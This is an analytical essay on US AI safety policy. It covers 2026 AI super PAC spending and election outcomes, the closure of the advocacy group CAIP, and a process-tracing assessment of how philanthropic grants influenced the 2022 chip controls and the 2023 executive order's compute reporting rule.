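Companies can also draft proposals before a crisis. By early November Anthropic had sent members of Congress its own draft bill, which borrows language from California law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a rule under which the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting. Members who want a bill when the new Congress meets in January can choose between this one and several of their own. It is less clear which committee will handle these bills, since Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

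## Advocacy and election spending

By December 2026 Congress had considered several AI safety bills and passed none. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group CAIP, had argued in 2025 that good policy ideas don't spread on their own, and that funders were paying for too much research and too little advocacy. A colleague added that this balance made little sense if transformative AI might arrive within five years. Large sums reached AI politics over the next year, but most went to election campaigns, and the biggest gifts came from AI companies, executives and investors.

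### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe counted about 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates at groups working on US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. His colleague thought five researchers per advocate was more realistic. Green-Lowe thought the ratio was backwards because, in his view, people already understand why AI companies have poor incentives to be careful, and changing those incentives takes political effort.

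The ratio of researchers to advocates depends heavily on how people are classified. If 13 of the advocates were counted as researchers, it would be five to one. If 30 of the researchers spent most of their time briefing officials, it would be two to one. Many jobs could go in either column. CSET's researchers, for example, also brief officials on their findings. The colleague counted a report as advocacy if an advocacy group handed it to congressional staff, even if its author never met any of them. The same report would probably have counted as research if a university had published it.

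The colleague's estimate of advocacy funding used a narrower definition, roughly the lobbying done by 501(c)(4) organisations. In published grants, this lobbying received less than 2% of AI safety funding. Donors don't publish every gift, so the colleague raised the figure to about 2.5%, or $20 million of an assumed $800 million a year. The colleague was 90% confident that the share lay between 1% and 15%, and thought total AI safety funding could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion. Advocacy could therefore have received between $4 million and $300 million.

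This percentage also looks worse than the staff count because its denominator is all AI safety funding, including technical research. Advocates made up 22% of the governance staff Green-Lowe counted. The staff count is a better guide for a funder dividing a governance budget.

### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP wanted Congress to license the most advanced AI models. Its model bill combined licences with independent audits, hardware security, liability reform and emergency powers. Its staff knew the bill was ambitious, so they also promoted smaller measures each year, such as protection for whistleblowers. In two years they held 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings that reached more than 150 staffers. They also ran an event where safety researchers demonstrated AI risks to officials, including Representative Bill Foster.

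According to a former employee, congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to draft bills in three cases, and one edit gave a safety office more powers. Such edits achieve little unless the bills become law. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It also endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, who later questioned AI chief executives in language similar to CAIP's candidate survey. The former employee admitted that nobody knows what difference CAIP made.

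CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported it more than once, but CAIP didn't win over enough other donors. It had also hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. People who knew the funders told the former employee that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy.

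CAIP's closure is therefore weak evidence that funders neglected advocacy, but other evidence is a little stronger. In 2025 the former employee found only one advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, among Open Philanthropy's published grants. More than ten programmes trained AI safety researchers, but none trained people specifically for advocacy.

### Why funders were cautious

Some funders worried that a weak advocacy group would use up the little time officials have for AI. Others feared that advocates would make AI a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that Congress would never repeal.

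Green-Lowe wanted federal legislation partly because it lasts, so a law passed now would still apply when AI became most dangerous. Full repeals are rare, at fewer than one per two-year Congress on average. The fear of a bad law comes from this same durability, so whether it is a reason to seek a law or to hold back depends on how confident you are that the law will help. CAIP's former employee suggested writing an expiry date into the law, which would limit the damage from a mistake but give up some of the durability Green-Lowe valued.

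Green-Lowe defended regulation with a calculation. He valued a life at $1 million and supposed that rules had a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths:

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $1 trillion

He put the cost of a strict system at about $1.06 billion a year, nearly all of it for industry. The expected benefit is far larger, but the calculation leaves out any chance that the rules make a catastrophe more likely. If that chance were also 0.1%, the expected benefit would be zero. Open Philanthropy was cautious in 2020 because of this uncertainty about whether the net effect would be good or bad.

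His narrower argument is more convincing. The measures he most wanted would make a company consult an auditor, insurer, regulator or protected internal researcher before releasing a billion-dollar model. Requiring a second opinion seems less likely to increase the risk of disaster than, say, banning open models.

On partisanship, CAIP's defenders replied that politicians would fight over AI whether or not safety advocates took part, and that careful advocates who worked with both parties might help. The 2026 election supported the first claim. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, reported that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, in both cases mostly to Republicans. Democrats then ran against the industry. But many voters still sided with neither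 party, so clumsy advocacy could have made the division worse.

### The super PACs

A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it helps. Fortune (2025) reported in August on the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network backed by Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It planned to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it thought would hold the AI industry back. Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which Fortune credited with helping to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, though Brown returned to the Senate in 2026.

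Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. It consists of a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Public First supports state AI laws, while Leading the Future wants a single federal framework. A third set of groups, which Gage calls AI Populists, objects mainly to who controls AI. Their funders include tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

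Money for advocacy comes from donors who face different legal limits:

| Who pays | What they can fund | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Research, fellowships and general support for charities, with little room for lobbying | Open Philanthropy's $101.9 million for CSET |
| AI companies | Lobbying groups and super PACs | Anthropic: $40 million to Public First Action |
| Executives and investors | The same, with their own money | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans: $25 million each to Leading the Future, counting the couple as one donor |
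| Employees | Campaigns, up to $7,000 per candidate over a primary and general election, as well as super PACs | Anthropic staff: over $880,000 to campaigns by the end of March 2026 |

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million on 21 July. In between, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's own total. If that total is right, the second gift brought it to at least $100 million, of which Anthropic supplied at most 40%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers also gave to Public First's PACs, so the combined share from the company and its staff is higher.

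Employees' direct gifts were much smaller but may have been more useful to candidates, who can spend them on staff or rallies as well as advertising. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic staff made 302 donations, from roughly 70 people if its average of $12,500 per donor is right. The largest sums went to Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for advanced AI developers, and to Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. Staff at Coefficient Giving also gave their own money to both candidates.

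### How much they spent

By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million, according to Gage, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from safety and populist groups. The figures come from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication whose main donor is Coefficient Giving. The tracker draws on Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, so anyone can check the figures.

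The total includes only independent expenditures, meaning spending for or against a candidate that the campaign doesn't control. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives more than $63 million for Public First alone, by the group's own account, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. These larger figures may include other costs and transfers, such as the $3 million Public First gave to another committee supporting Wiener.

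The $27.9 million for the industry's side is probably too low even as a count of independent expenditures. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries alone. The Intercept found another $7.4 million in general election races by 26 October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis, adds that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

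Fundraising totals can overstate spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors, but the recipients hadn't spent it all. Leading the Future's main committee took in about $76 million by 14 October and passed $47 million to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*, so adding the committees' totals would count some money twice. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network had claimed more than $140 million by April. Some of the difference may have gone to its 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed.

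Reports on the last weeks of the campaign were due on 3 December, and Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) drew on that week's filings to report that Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $2.5 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. Such gifts aren't part of the $72.3 million, though they may buy more influence over federal AI policy than an advertisement in a House race. On 1 December Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) listed $2.51 million that Building the Future, a late addition to the Leading the Future network, had spent on one Senate candidate. The tracker's fundraising data for the committee ended on 30 September, so it showed no money raised and did not yet identify the donors.

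### Did urgency cause the shift?

The order of events suggests that opponents' spending moved donors more than urgency did. In 2025, CAIP argued to donors that short timelines made its work urgent, but it couldn't raise enough to stay open. The opponents' group Leading the Future launched that August, and Public First formed in response. Anthropic's first gift to Public First, in February 2026, was $20 million, which is as much as a former CAIP employee thought all donors together gave to AI safety advocacy in a year.

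Public First Action's organisers told Axios that its fundraising had surged because of a backlash against the industry's super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* quotes a donor to a safety PAC who gave a similar reason: "The OpenAI/a16z PAC motivated me in particular." The organisers have an incentive to give this explanation, since a threat from billionaires helps them raise money. The donor's account is better evidence, but it comes from only one person.

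Opponents' spending explains when donors gave better than it explains who they were. Many of the donors at Anthropic and in the effective altruism movement had long believed that AI could be catastrophic, and without that belief a super PAC attacking Bores might have meant little to them. They had also become rich enough to give on this scale, and Anthropic had a business reason to care about regulation. So urgency was probably part of the motive, even though it hadn't been enough to get CAIP funded.

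Advocacy also helped to provoke the industry. An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) describes an early advertisement against Bores that attacked the RAISE Act as part of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Safety advocates had worked with him on the law. After that win in the state legislature, the industry in effect paid to punish him, and other donors then paid to defend him. A funder considering advocacy should weigh the opposition's likely response against the expected benefits.

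The election calendar also influenced spending. Midterms come every four years, so both networks would have had reason to spend in 2026 whether they expected transformative AI in 2028 or 2045. Leading the Future called its work a "multi-cycle effort" and ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent.

### Whether the money changed results

Forty-one of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, with two races undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won. Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence that it was more effective, because it spent heavily on candidates who were likely to win anyway. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points to two Texas Republicans who received $747,550 and $511,025 from the network and won primaries that "were never close". By The Intercept's count,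 only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races.

Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general election races it chose. The most surprising loss was Senator Darline Graham's in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Press estimates of the network's spending on her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites a New York Times report that Brockman had backed out of giving the network another $25 million in September.

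Party predicted the results much better than AI money did. Public First's best-known Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, in a very good year for Democrats. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, also found that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Elon Musk gave at least $100,000 each to 40 candidates, and only two won. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla have found that brief contact from campaigns has almost no effect on how people vote in general elections.

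The populist groups had the most impressive record, with all 11 of their targets losing. These were ten people, because one senator was on two groups' lists, and nine of them were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a sitting Democrat in Los Angeles. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 for the challenger who beat him. The national swing to Democrats can't easily explain his defeat, though one race isn't enough to show that the money caused it.

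Primaries are a better place to look for an effect, because voters can't rely on party labels. Bores's race in Manhattan drew the most AI money. Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost to Micah Lasher in June. The side that spent almost twice as much lost, so the result is poor evidence for the power of money in general. Attacks may work better than praise, or Bores might have lost by more without the help. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House with Public First's support.

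Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening legislators than about winning particular seats. Colin McGlynn of the advocacy group Demand Progress Action said in The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* that Leading the Future had copied the crypto industry's strategy of spending early "to scare people into line". He thought voters' anger about data centres had since weakened the strategy. The threat of election spending didn't stop members of Congress from sponsoring bills after the Hugging Face break-in. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, whom Leading the Future had endorsed, co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, though critics think the bill would override state laws, as the group wants.

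These campaigns also gave winning candidates little mandate on AI policy. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI groups on both sides used names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and ran advertisements that never mentioned AI. Members elected with this help know what the donors want but can't claim that voters asked for it.

### Dependence on Anthropic

Critics accuse groups that warn about AI's harms of serving Anthropic, as Crozier (2026) did in September in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Anthropic was in fact Public First Action's largest known donor, Moskovitz had invested in the company, and Karnofsky is married to its president. Critics made a similar objection to Horizon's fellows in 2023, but it is stronger when the money comes from Anthropic, which would have to obey the rules Public First supports and could benefit if they hurt its rivals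 more.

Some people in the safety movement suspect the opposite, that friendships and investments make large funders reluctant to pay for pressure on AI companies. That reluctance might help explain why CAIP struggled. The two complaints can't both be fully right about the same organisations, but a company could favour rules it can easily meet while discouraging groups that want stricter ones.

One test of the charge is whether the recipients ever disagree with Anthropic. Public First Action opposes federal limits on state laws unless adequate federal safeguards replace them, and Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on incident reporting. The two positions conflict if Public First Action considers the bill's safeguards inadequate, so its response to the bill in the new Congress should be revealing. The populist groups are less open to the charge because much of their money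 comes from unions and Democratic donors.

Only some campaign finance reformers treat the two networks alike. Campaign Legal Center sees the gifts from both Anthropic and OpenAI's leaders as an industry's attempt to buy influence. McGlynn would prefer that none of these PACs existed, but while they do, he is glad that some of the money supports regulation. The Democratic National Committee has proposed requiring candidates in its 2028 presidential primary debates to agree to denounce certain advertisements by outside groups. The rule would apply to super PACs and 501(c)(4)s that support a candidate or attack a rival, so it would cover advertisements by both Public First and Leading the Future.

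## What funded people and ideas contributed to AI policy in 2023

Government action on AI first surged in 2023, three years before the election spending of 2026. Grants to CSET, RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, came early enough to affect that surge, and people from these organisations were close to several of its main decisions. That is only weak evidence of influence, because officials also hire and consult people who already agree with them. Political scientists test claims of influence with a method called process tracing.

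### Testing whether a grant caused a policy

Process tracing means looking closely at one case for evidence that fits one explanation better than its rivals. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests and illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer dies of a blow to the head.

An explanation has to pass a hoop test to remain possible, but passing doesn't prove it. One suspect in the story carried a possible murder weapon, which kept him under suspicion but didn't prove his guilt. For a grant, the usual hoop test is timing, because a report that came out after a decision can't have caused it. BetterEvaluation, a website for evaluators, also uses timing as its example.

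Smoking-gun evidence is enough to accept an explanation, but its absence doesn't rule the explanation out. A White House draft with a grantee's paragraph pasted into it would be smoking-gun evidence that the grantee influenced the policy. Most grantees who influenced a policy would not leave such clear evidence.

Collier calls weaker clues, such as the bill for an expensive dress in Straker's pocket, "straws in the wind." Evidence that is both necessary and sufficient is "doubly decisive," but researchers rarely find it in a single document.

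Andrew Bennett, whose version of the tests Collier adapted, later argued in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) that "necessary" and "sufficient" are too absolute, since no evidence should make anyone completely certain. Bayes' rule replaces them with degrees. Suppose an analyst starts with an even chance that a grant caused a policy. If *a* is the chance of finding a piece of evidence when the grant did cause it, and *b* is the chance of finding the same evidence when it didn't, then after finding it the analyst should believe in the grant's influence with probability

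*a* / (*a* + *b*)

The values of *a* and *b* below are invented to show how the tests differ.

| Test | *a* | *b* | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

Most public evidence about AI grants is hoop-test evidence, such as a funded expert having worked in the right office or a funded report having come out before the decision. The funder's case would be weaker if such facts were missing, but finding them should raise the chance that the case is right from 50% to only about 60%.

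For a grant to influence policy through research, the money has to produce the research, the research has to reach officials, and the officials have to act on it. If each step has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that all three happen is 0.8³, or about 51%. A grant can also change a policy's date or wording without being the reason the policy exists.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

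OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The following March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking companies to pause work on their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety collected signatures from researchers and company heads for a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $5.2 million late in 2022.

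In July seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their systems before release and protect their model weights, and eight more had made such promises by September. That month Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held the first of nine closed forums for senators, researchers and technology executives. Photographs show at least two Horizon fellows in the room.

On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Two days later, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that would test advanced models.

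### What the order required

The White House's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, covers far more than advanced models. Its eight guiding principles include support for workers, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection. People worried about transformative AI cared most about a reporting rule in section 4.2, which relied on the Defense Production Act.

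The rule applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by evading human control. Commerce had 90 days to make their developers report three things:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training from attack
- who held the model weights, and how they protected them
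- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the rule would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if they could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 1 million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to train a model that reached the main threshold.

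*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's executive order the first living example of a threshold based on computing power. No publicly known model had crossed it when Biden signed the order. The rule gave the government information about models above the threshold but no power to stop them, and the Commerce Department could change the threshold as the technology advanced.

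### Four chains from grant to policy

The table grades the evidence for each step between philanthropic money and four outcomes. Strong evidence is documents, or facts that both sides accept. Fair evidence is a participant's account, or a close match in content and timing. Weak evidence is association alone.

| Outcome | Money to people or research | People or research to officials | Officials to policy |
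|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 chip controls | Strong (CSET) | Strong | Fair |
| Reporting rule in the 2023 order | Fair (CSET and RAND) | Strong | Fair |
| The 10²⁶ threshold | Strong (GovAI) | Weak | Fair |
| British AI Safety Institute | Fair (GovAI and safety evaluators) | Fair | Weak |

### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make advanced chips. The controls also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology.

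CSET had studied the chip supply chain since 2019, and its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the White House in March 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) established from federal records that Matheny then brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's programme on AI and cyber operations. Saif Khan, who wrote CSET's main studies of AI chips, also moved to the White House. The link between Open Philanthropy's grant and the officials who worked on the controls is therefore close and well documented.

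Buchanan joined the government on loan from Georgetown under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers paid for his work in office. Open Philanthropy had funded the research that built his reputation and made the government want him, which is a less direct link than the newspaper's headline suggests.

Buchanan described what happened next in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. A small group, including Khan and two other White House officials, Tarun Chhabra and Chris McGuire, arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, listened to them while most of Washington was busy with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Getting the other departments to agree took until autumn 2022. Buchanan recalled a colleague telling him he had worked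 out the theory, "but what we're doing here is practice". By his account, the theory was already on paper in 2019 and 2020.

Buchanan's account is the best evidence that a grant contributed to a policy, though he has a stake in the story. It also contains the strongest alternative explanation. He said that the controls made sense without any belief in human-level AI, and that officials had justified them by pointing to the use of advanced chips in designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology. An administration that wanted to stay ahead of China might well have restricted chips without CSET, though perhaps later, or with less attention to the kind that AI needs.

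Buchanan might also have reached the White House without CSET. He began to study AI around 2015, before CSET existed, and at Harvard he wrote an early guide to machine learning for policymakers. He credits his conviction about computing power largely to a 2020 paper from Dario Amodei's team, then at OpenAI, and to OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-3 that May.

The export controls came almost eight weeks before ChatGPT, so the publicity that followed ChatGPT can't have caused them. Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020, before Anthropic existed, that the United States should focus on computing power. Critics point to Moskovitz's early 2021 investment in Anthropic, which supports export controls, but that investment can't explain how Buchanan came to his view. It could still be a reason to keep people like him away from decisions that affect a donor's holdings.

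Expertise in the White House did not guarantee a well-designed rule. Buchanan wished officials had used in 2022 the technical measure they adopted a year later, and had restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component AI chips need, much sooner. Nvidia had meanwhile designed versions of its chips that stayed within the first limits. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan, said exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began. Buchanan thought the best argument against the policy was that the government couldn't enforce it, because the Commerce bureau in charge was chronically short of money. He said nobody had made this argument to him, and he didn't accept it, but a study of how the bureau works could have tested whether it was able to enforce the rule before the rule took effect.

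### RAND and the executive order

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Matheny, who had led RAND since 2022, could spend both grants at his discretion. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with him in the White House, was also at RAND. Buchanan was still in government and became Biden's special adviser on AI in June.

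Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in writing the order. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who opposed the order, summarised the article in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). The article reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4, which contains the reporting rule. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations on some provisions, and in 2025 RAND told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements are compatible. All sides agree that RAND contributed, but they disagree about how much of its text survived.

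Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, 41 days before Biden signed it. Both texts are public. But Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, asked for considerably more than the order delivered.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them and check customers who run very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second; cloud companies were to report foreign customers who train large models |
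| Security rules for developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Those developers describe the security they already have |
| Independent assessment before and during training and before release, with the option of holding back unsafe models | Developers report the results of red-team tests |
| A safe harbour for companies that share safety problems | The reporting rule has none |
| Identity checks on customers of gene-synthesis companies, and screening of the sequences they order | A screening framework, which agencies enforce through conditions on research funding |

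The order covered nearly all of Alstott's subjects, but it replaced his requirements on AI developers with duties to report. Its threshold for clusters, 10²⁰ operations a second, was also higher than his. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach it only if each chip could perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, more than Nvidia's leading chip of 2023 could. If RAND staff wrote the first version of section 4, officials or lawyers seem to have weakened it considerably.

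The match is still close enough to count as fair evidence, but only the drafts could show whether officials took the ideas from Alstott. He had recently worked in the White House and might have been recommending what he knew they were already considering.

The grants' contribution is harder to establish than RAND's. Alstott had managed AI and biosecurity projects at IARPA, the intelligence research agency that Matheny once ran, and he was already circulating a detailed AI policy proposal in April 2023, the month of the first grant. RAND also runs four research centres for the federal government and would have advised officials anyway. The money probably paid for more time from people who had formed their views and contacts years earlier. This supports making quick grants to experienced people, but it is weak evidence of what the same sum would have achieved with a new team.

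### Where 10²⁶ came from

Researchers at GovAI had argued for years that computing power was a good thing to regulate, because it is measurable and only a few companies can afford the largest amounts. In July 2023, GovAI staff and people from AI companies, universities and think tanks proposed rules for the most capable models and gave 10²⁶ operations as an example threshold. Alstott used the same figure in September, and the White House used it in October.

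The appearance of 10²⁶ three times in four months suggests that the number spread from one source to the next, but people could also have reached it independently. GPT-4, the most heavily trained model of the time by outside estimates, had used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so anyone who wanted a round number that would exempt every existing model and cover the next generation would have arrived at 10²⁶. Alstott gave that reason himself, describing the figure as several times larger than any AI system to date. But the European Union later chose 10²⁵, so the figure in the order was not the only one open to officials.

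Other groups were giving the White House similar advice. In July 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) suggested tracking the data centres that could train the most advanced models and checking the identity of their largest customers. Open Philanthropy had funded CNAS too. This makes it more likely that funded work as a whole influenced the rule, but harder to credit GovAI in particular. AI companies had also supported a threshold, and some of their staff co-wrote GovAI's proposal.

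The AI safety community was divided on the 10²⁶ threshold. *On the Executive Order*, a LessWrong post, included a reaction that called it "extremely high" for a rule that only required reporting. The post itself argued that a much lower threshold would have been a strategic error and very hard to sell to the administration, since it would have immediately affected more than the major companies. If that is right, politics influenced the choice as much as research on computing power did.

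### Funded researchers and the British institute

The link from funding to Britain's AI Safety Institute is the least well documented. Politico wrote in October 2023 that researchers "affiliated with effective altruism" and focused on long-term risks largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but the article named none of them.

Some of the connections are on the public record. In the spring of 2023, Britain set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. Its early partners included the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement, and ARC Evals (now METR), a nonprofit that tested whether AI models could act dangerously on their own. Jade Leung, who had helped found GovAI and then worked at OpenAI, joined the taskforce that autumn. Such groups helped the taskforce start faster, because without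 them it would have had fewer people to hire and fewer existing tests to use.

Funded people and ideas are a much less likely explanation of why the taskforce existed. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023 and wanted Britain to lead on AI safety. Ian Hogarth, the investor he chose to run the taskforce, had published an essay that April warning about a race to build "God-like AI". The Treasury's £100 million, roughly $125 million at the time, was about 23 times Open Philanthropy's April grant to RAND. A philanthropist could supply people for such a body without having to persuade the government to pay for it.

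### Other people who wanted the same things

Companies had commercial reasons to welcome a modest rule. The reporting duty covered much of what the leading developers had promised in July, and it would have applied to any rival that reached their scale. Open Philanthropy and its critics disagreed about whether such rules would burden or protect the largest companies, but a president could easily adopt a rule that those companies had largely accepted in advance.

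Civil-rights researchers influenced a larger part of the order than the safety groups did. In October 2022 the White House science office had published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a nonbinding set of principles on issues such as discrimination and privacy. In the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) interview *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan said the order took much of that vision and made it more concrete. The order names the *Blueprint* as one of the steps it builds on. When Matheny testified on AI before senators in March 2023, the other two witnesses (U.S. Senate, 2023) were Alexandra Reeve Givens, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had co-written the *Blueprint*.

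Venkatasubramanian was among the sharpest critics of Open Philanthropy's network, but he shared its belief that the policy window was short. He told Politico that people felt they had a single chance before Congress lost interest, and he worried that those concerned with extinction would use it up. The executive order ended up addressing both groups' concerns, which a president can do more easily than a Congress that has to pass each measure.

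Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also had ties to the White House, as Open Philanthropy did. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salary of an official who became chief of staff at the science office. Crediting the order to one network therefore requires explaining why another with similar access mattered less.

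Media attention after ChatGPT helps explain why governments acted in 2023, and company promises help explain why the reporting rule met little resistance. Neither explains details such as the lower threshold for biological models, which more likely came from specialist advice. Biosecurity had been a funding priority for Open Philanthropy for years, and Alstott linked it closely to AI in his testimony.

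The government also built expertise without philanthropic help. Buchanan estimated that it hired more than a thousand people for AI work across many agencies in 2023 and 2024. The fellowships described earlier had together placed only a few hundred people since 2015, and most of them weren't working for agencies in those two years.

### Licensing, which failed

Some of the same people wanted companies to need a government license to build or release the most capable AI models. On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee, and Paul Scharre of CNAS, whose research Open Philanthropy had funded, also supported it.

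Sam Altman endorsed licensing before the Senate in May 2023, as CNAS (2023) noted in its comments on the hearing. At a later hearing, which Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* records, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed a licensing regime first among the standards on which he saw bipartisan agreement forming. He and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, included it in their plan for legislation. Some in the industry disagreed, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that licensing looked like "picking winners".

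Congress never passed a licensing law, and the order didn't try to introduce licensing. The idea returned unexpectedly in 2026. Encode AI, an advocacy group, described press reports that the Trump White House was considering government testing and approval before release. The economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the process to approving "an FDA drug". After industry complaints, the order that President Trump signed in June forbade agencies to impose licensing or preclearance, according to Defense One (2026). It encouraged companies to give the government access 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier outline.

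The same experts promoted licensing and reporting in the same months, with the same funding and contacts. Licensing needed a new law, an agency to run it and the power to refuse a company, while reporting needed a president's signature and an existing statute. If access to officials were enough, licensing should have done better, especially since OpenAI's chief executive supported it. The funded experts seem to have influenced the details of what officials could do on their own, but seem to have had little power to expand what officials could do.

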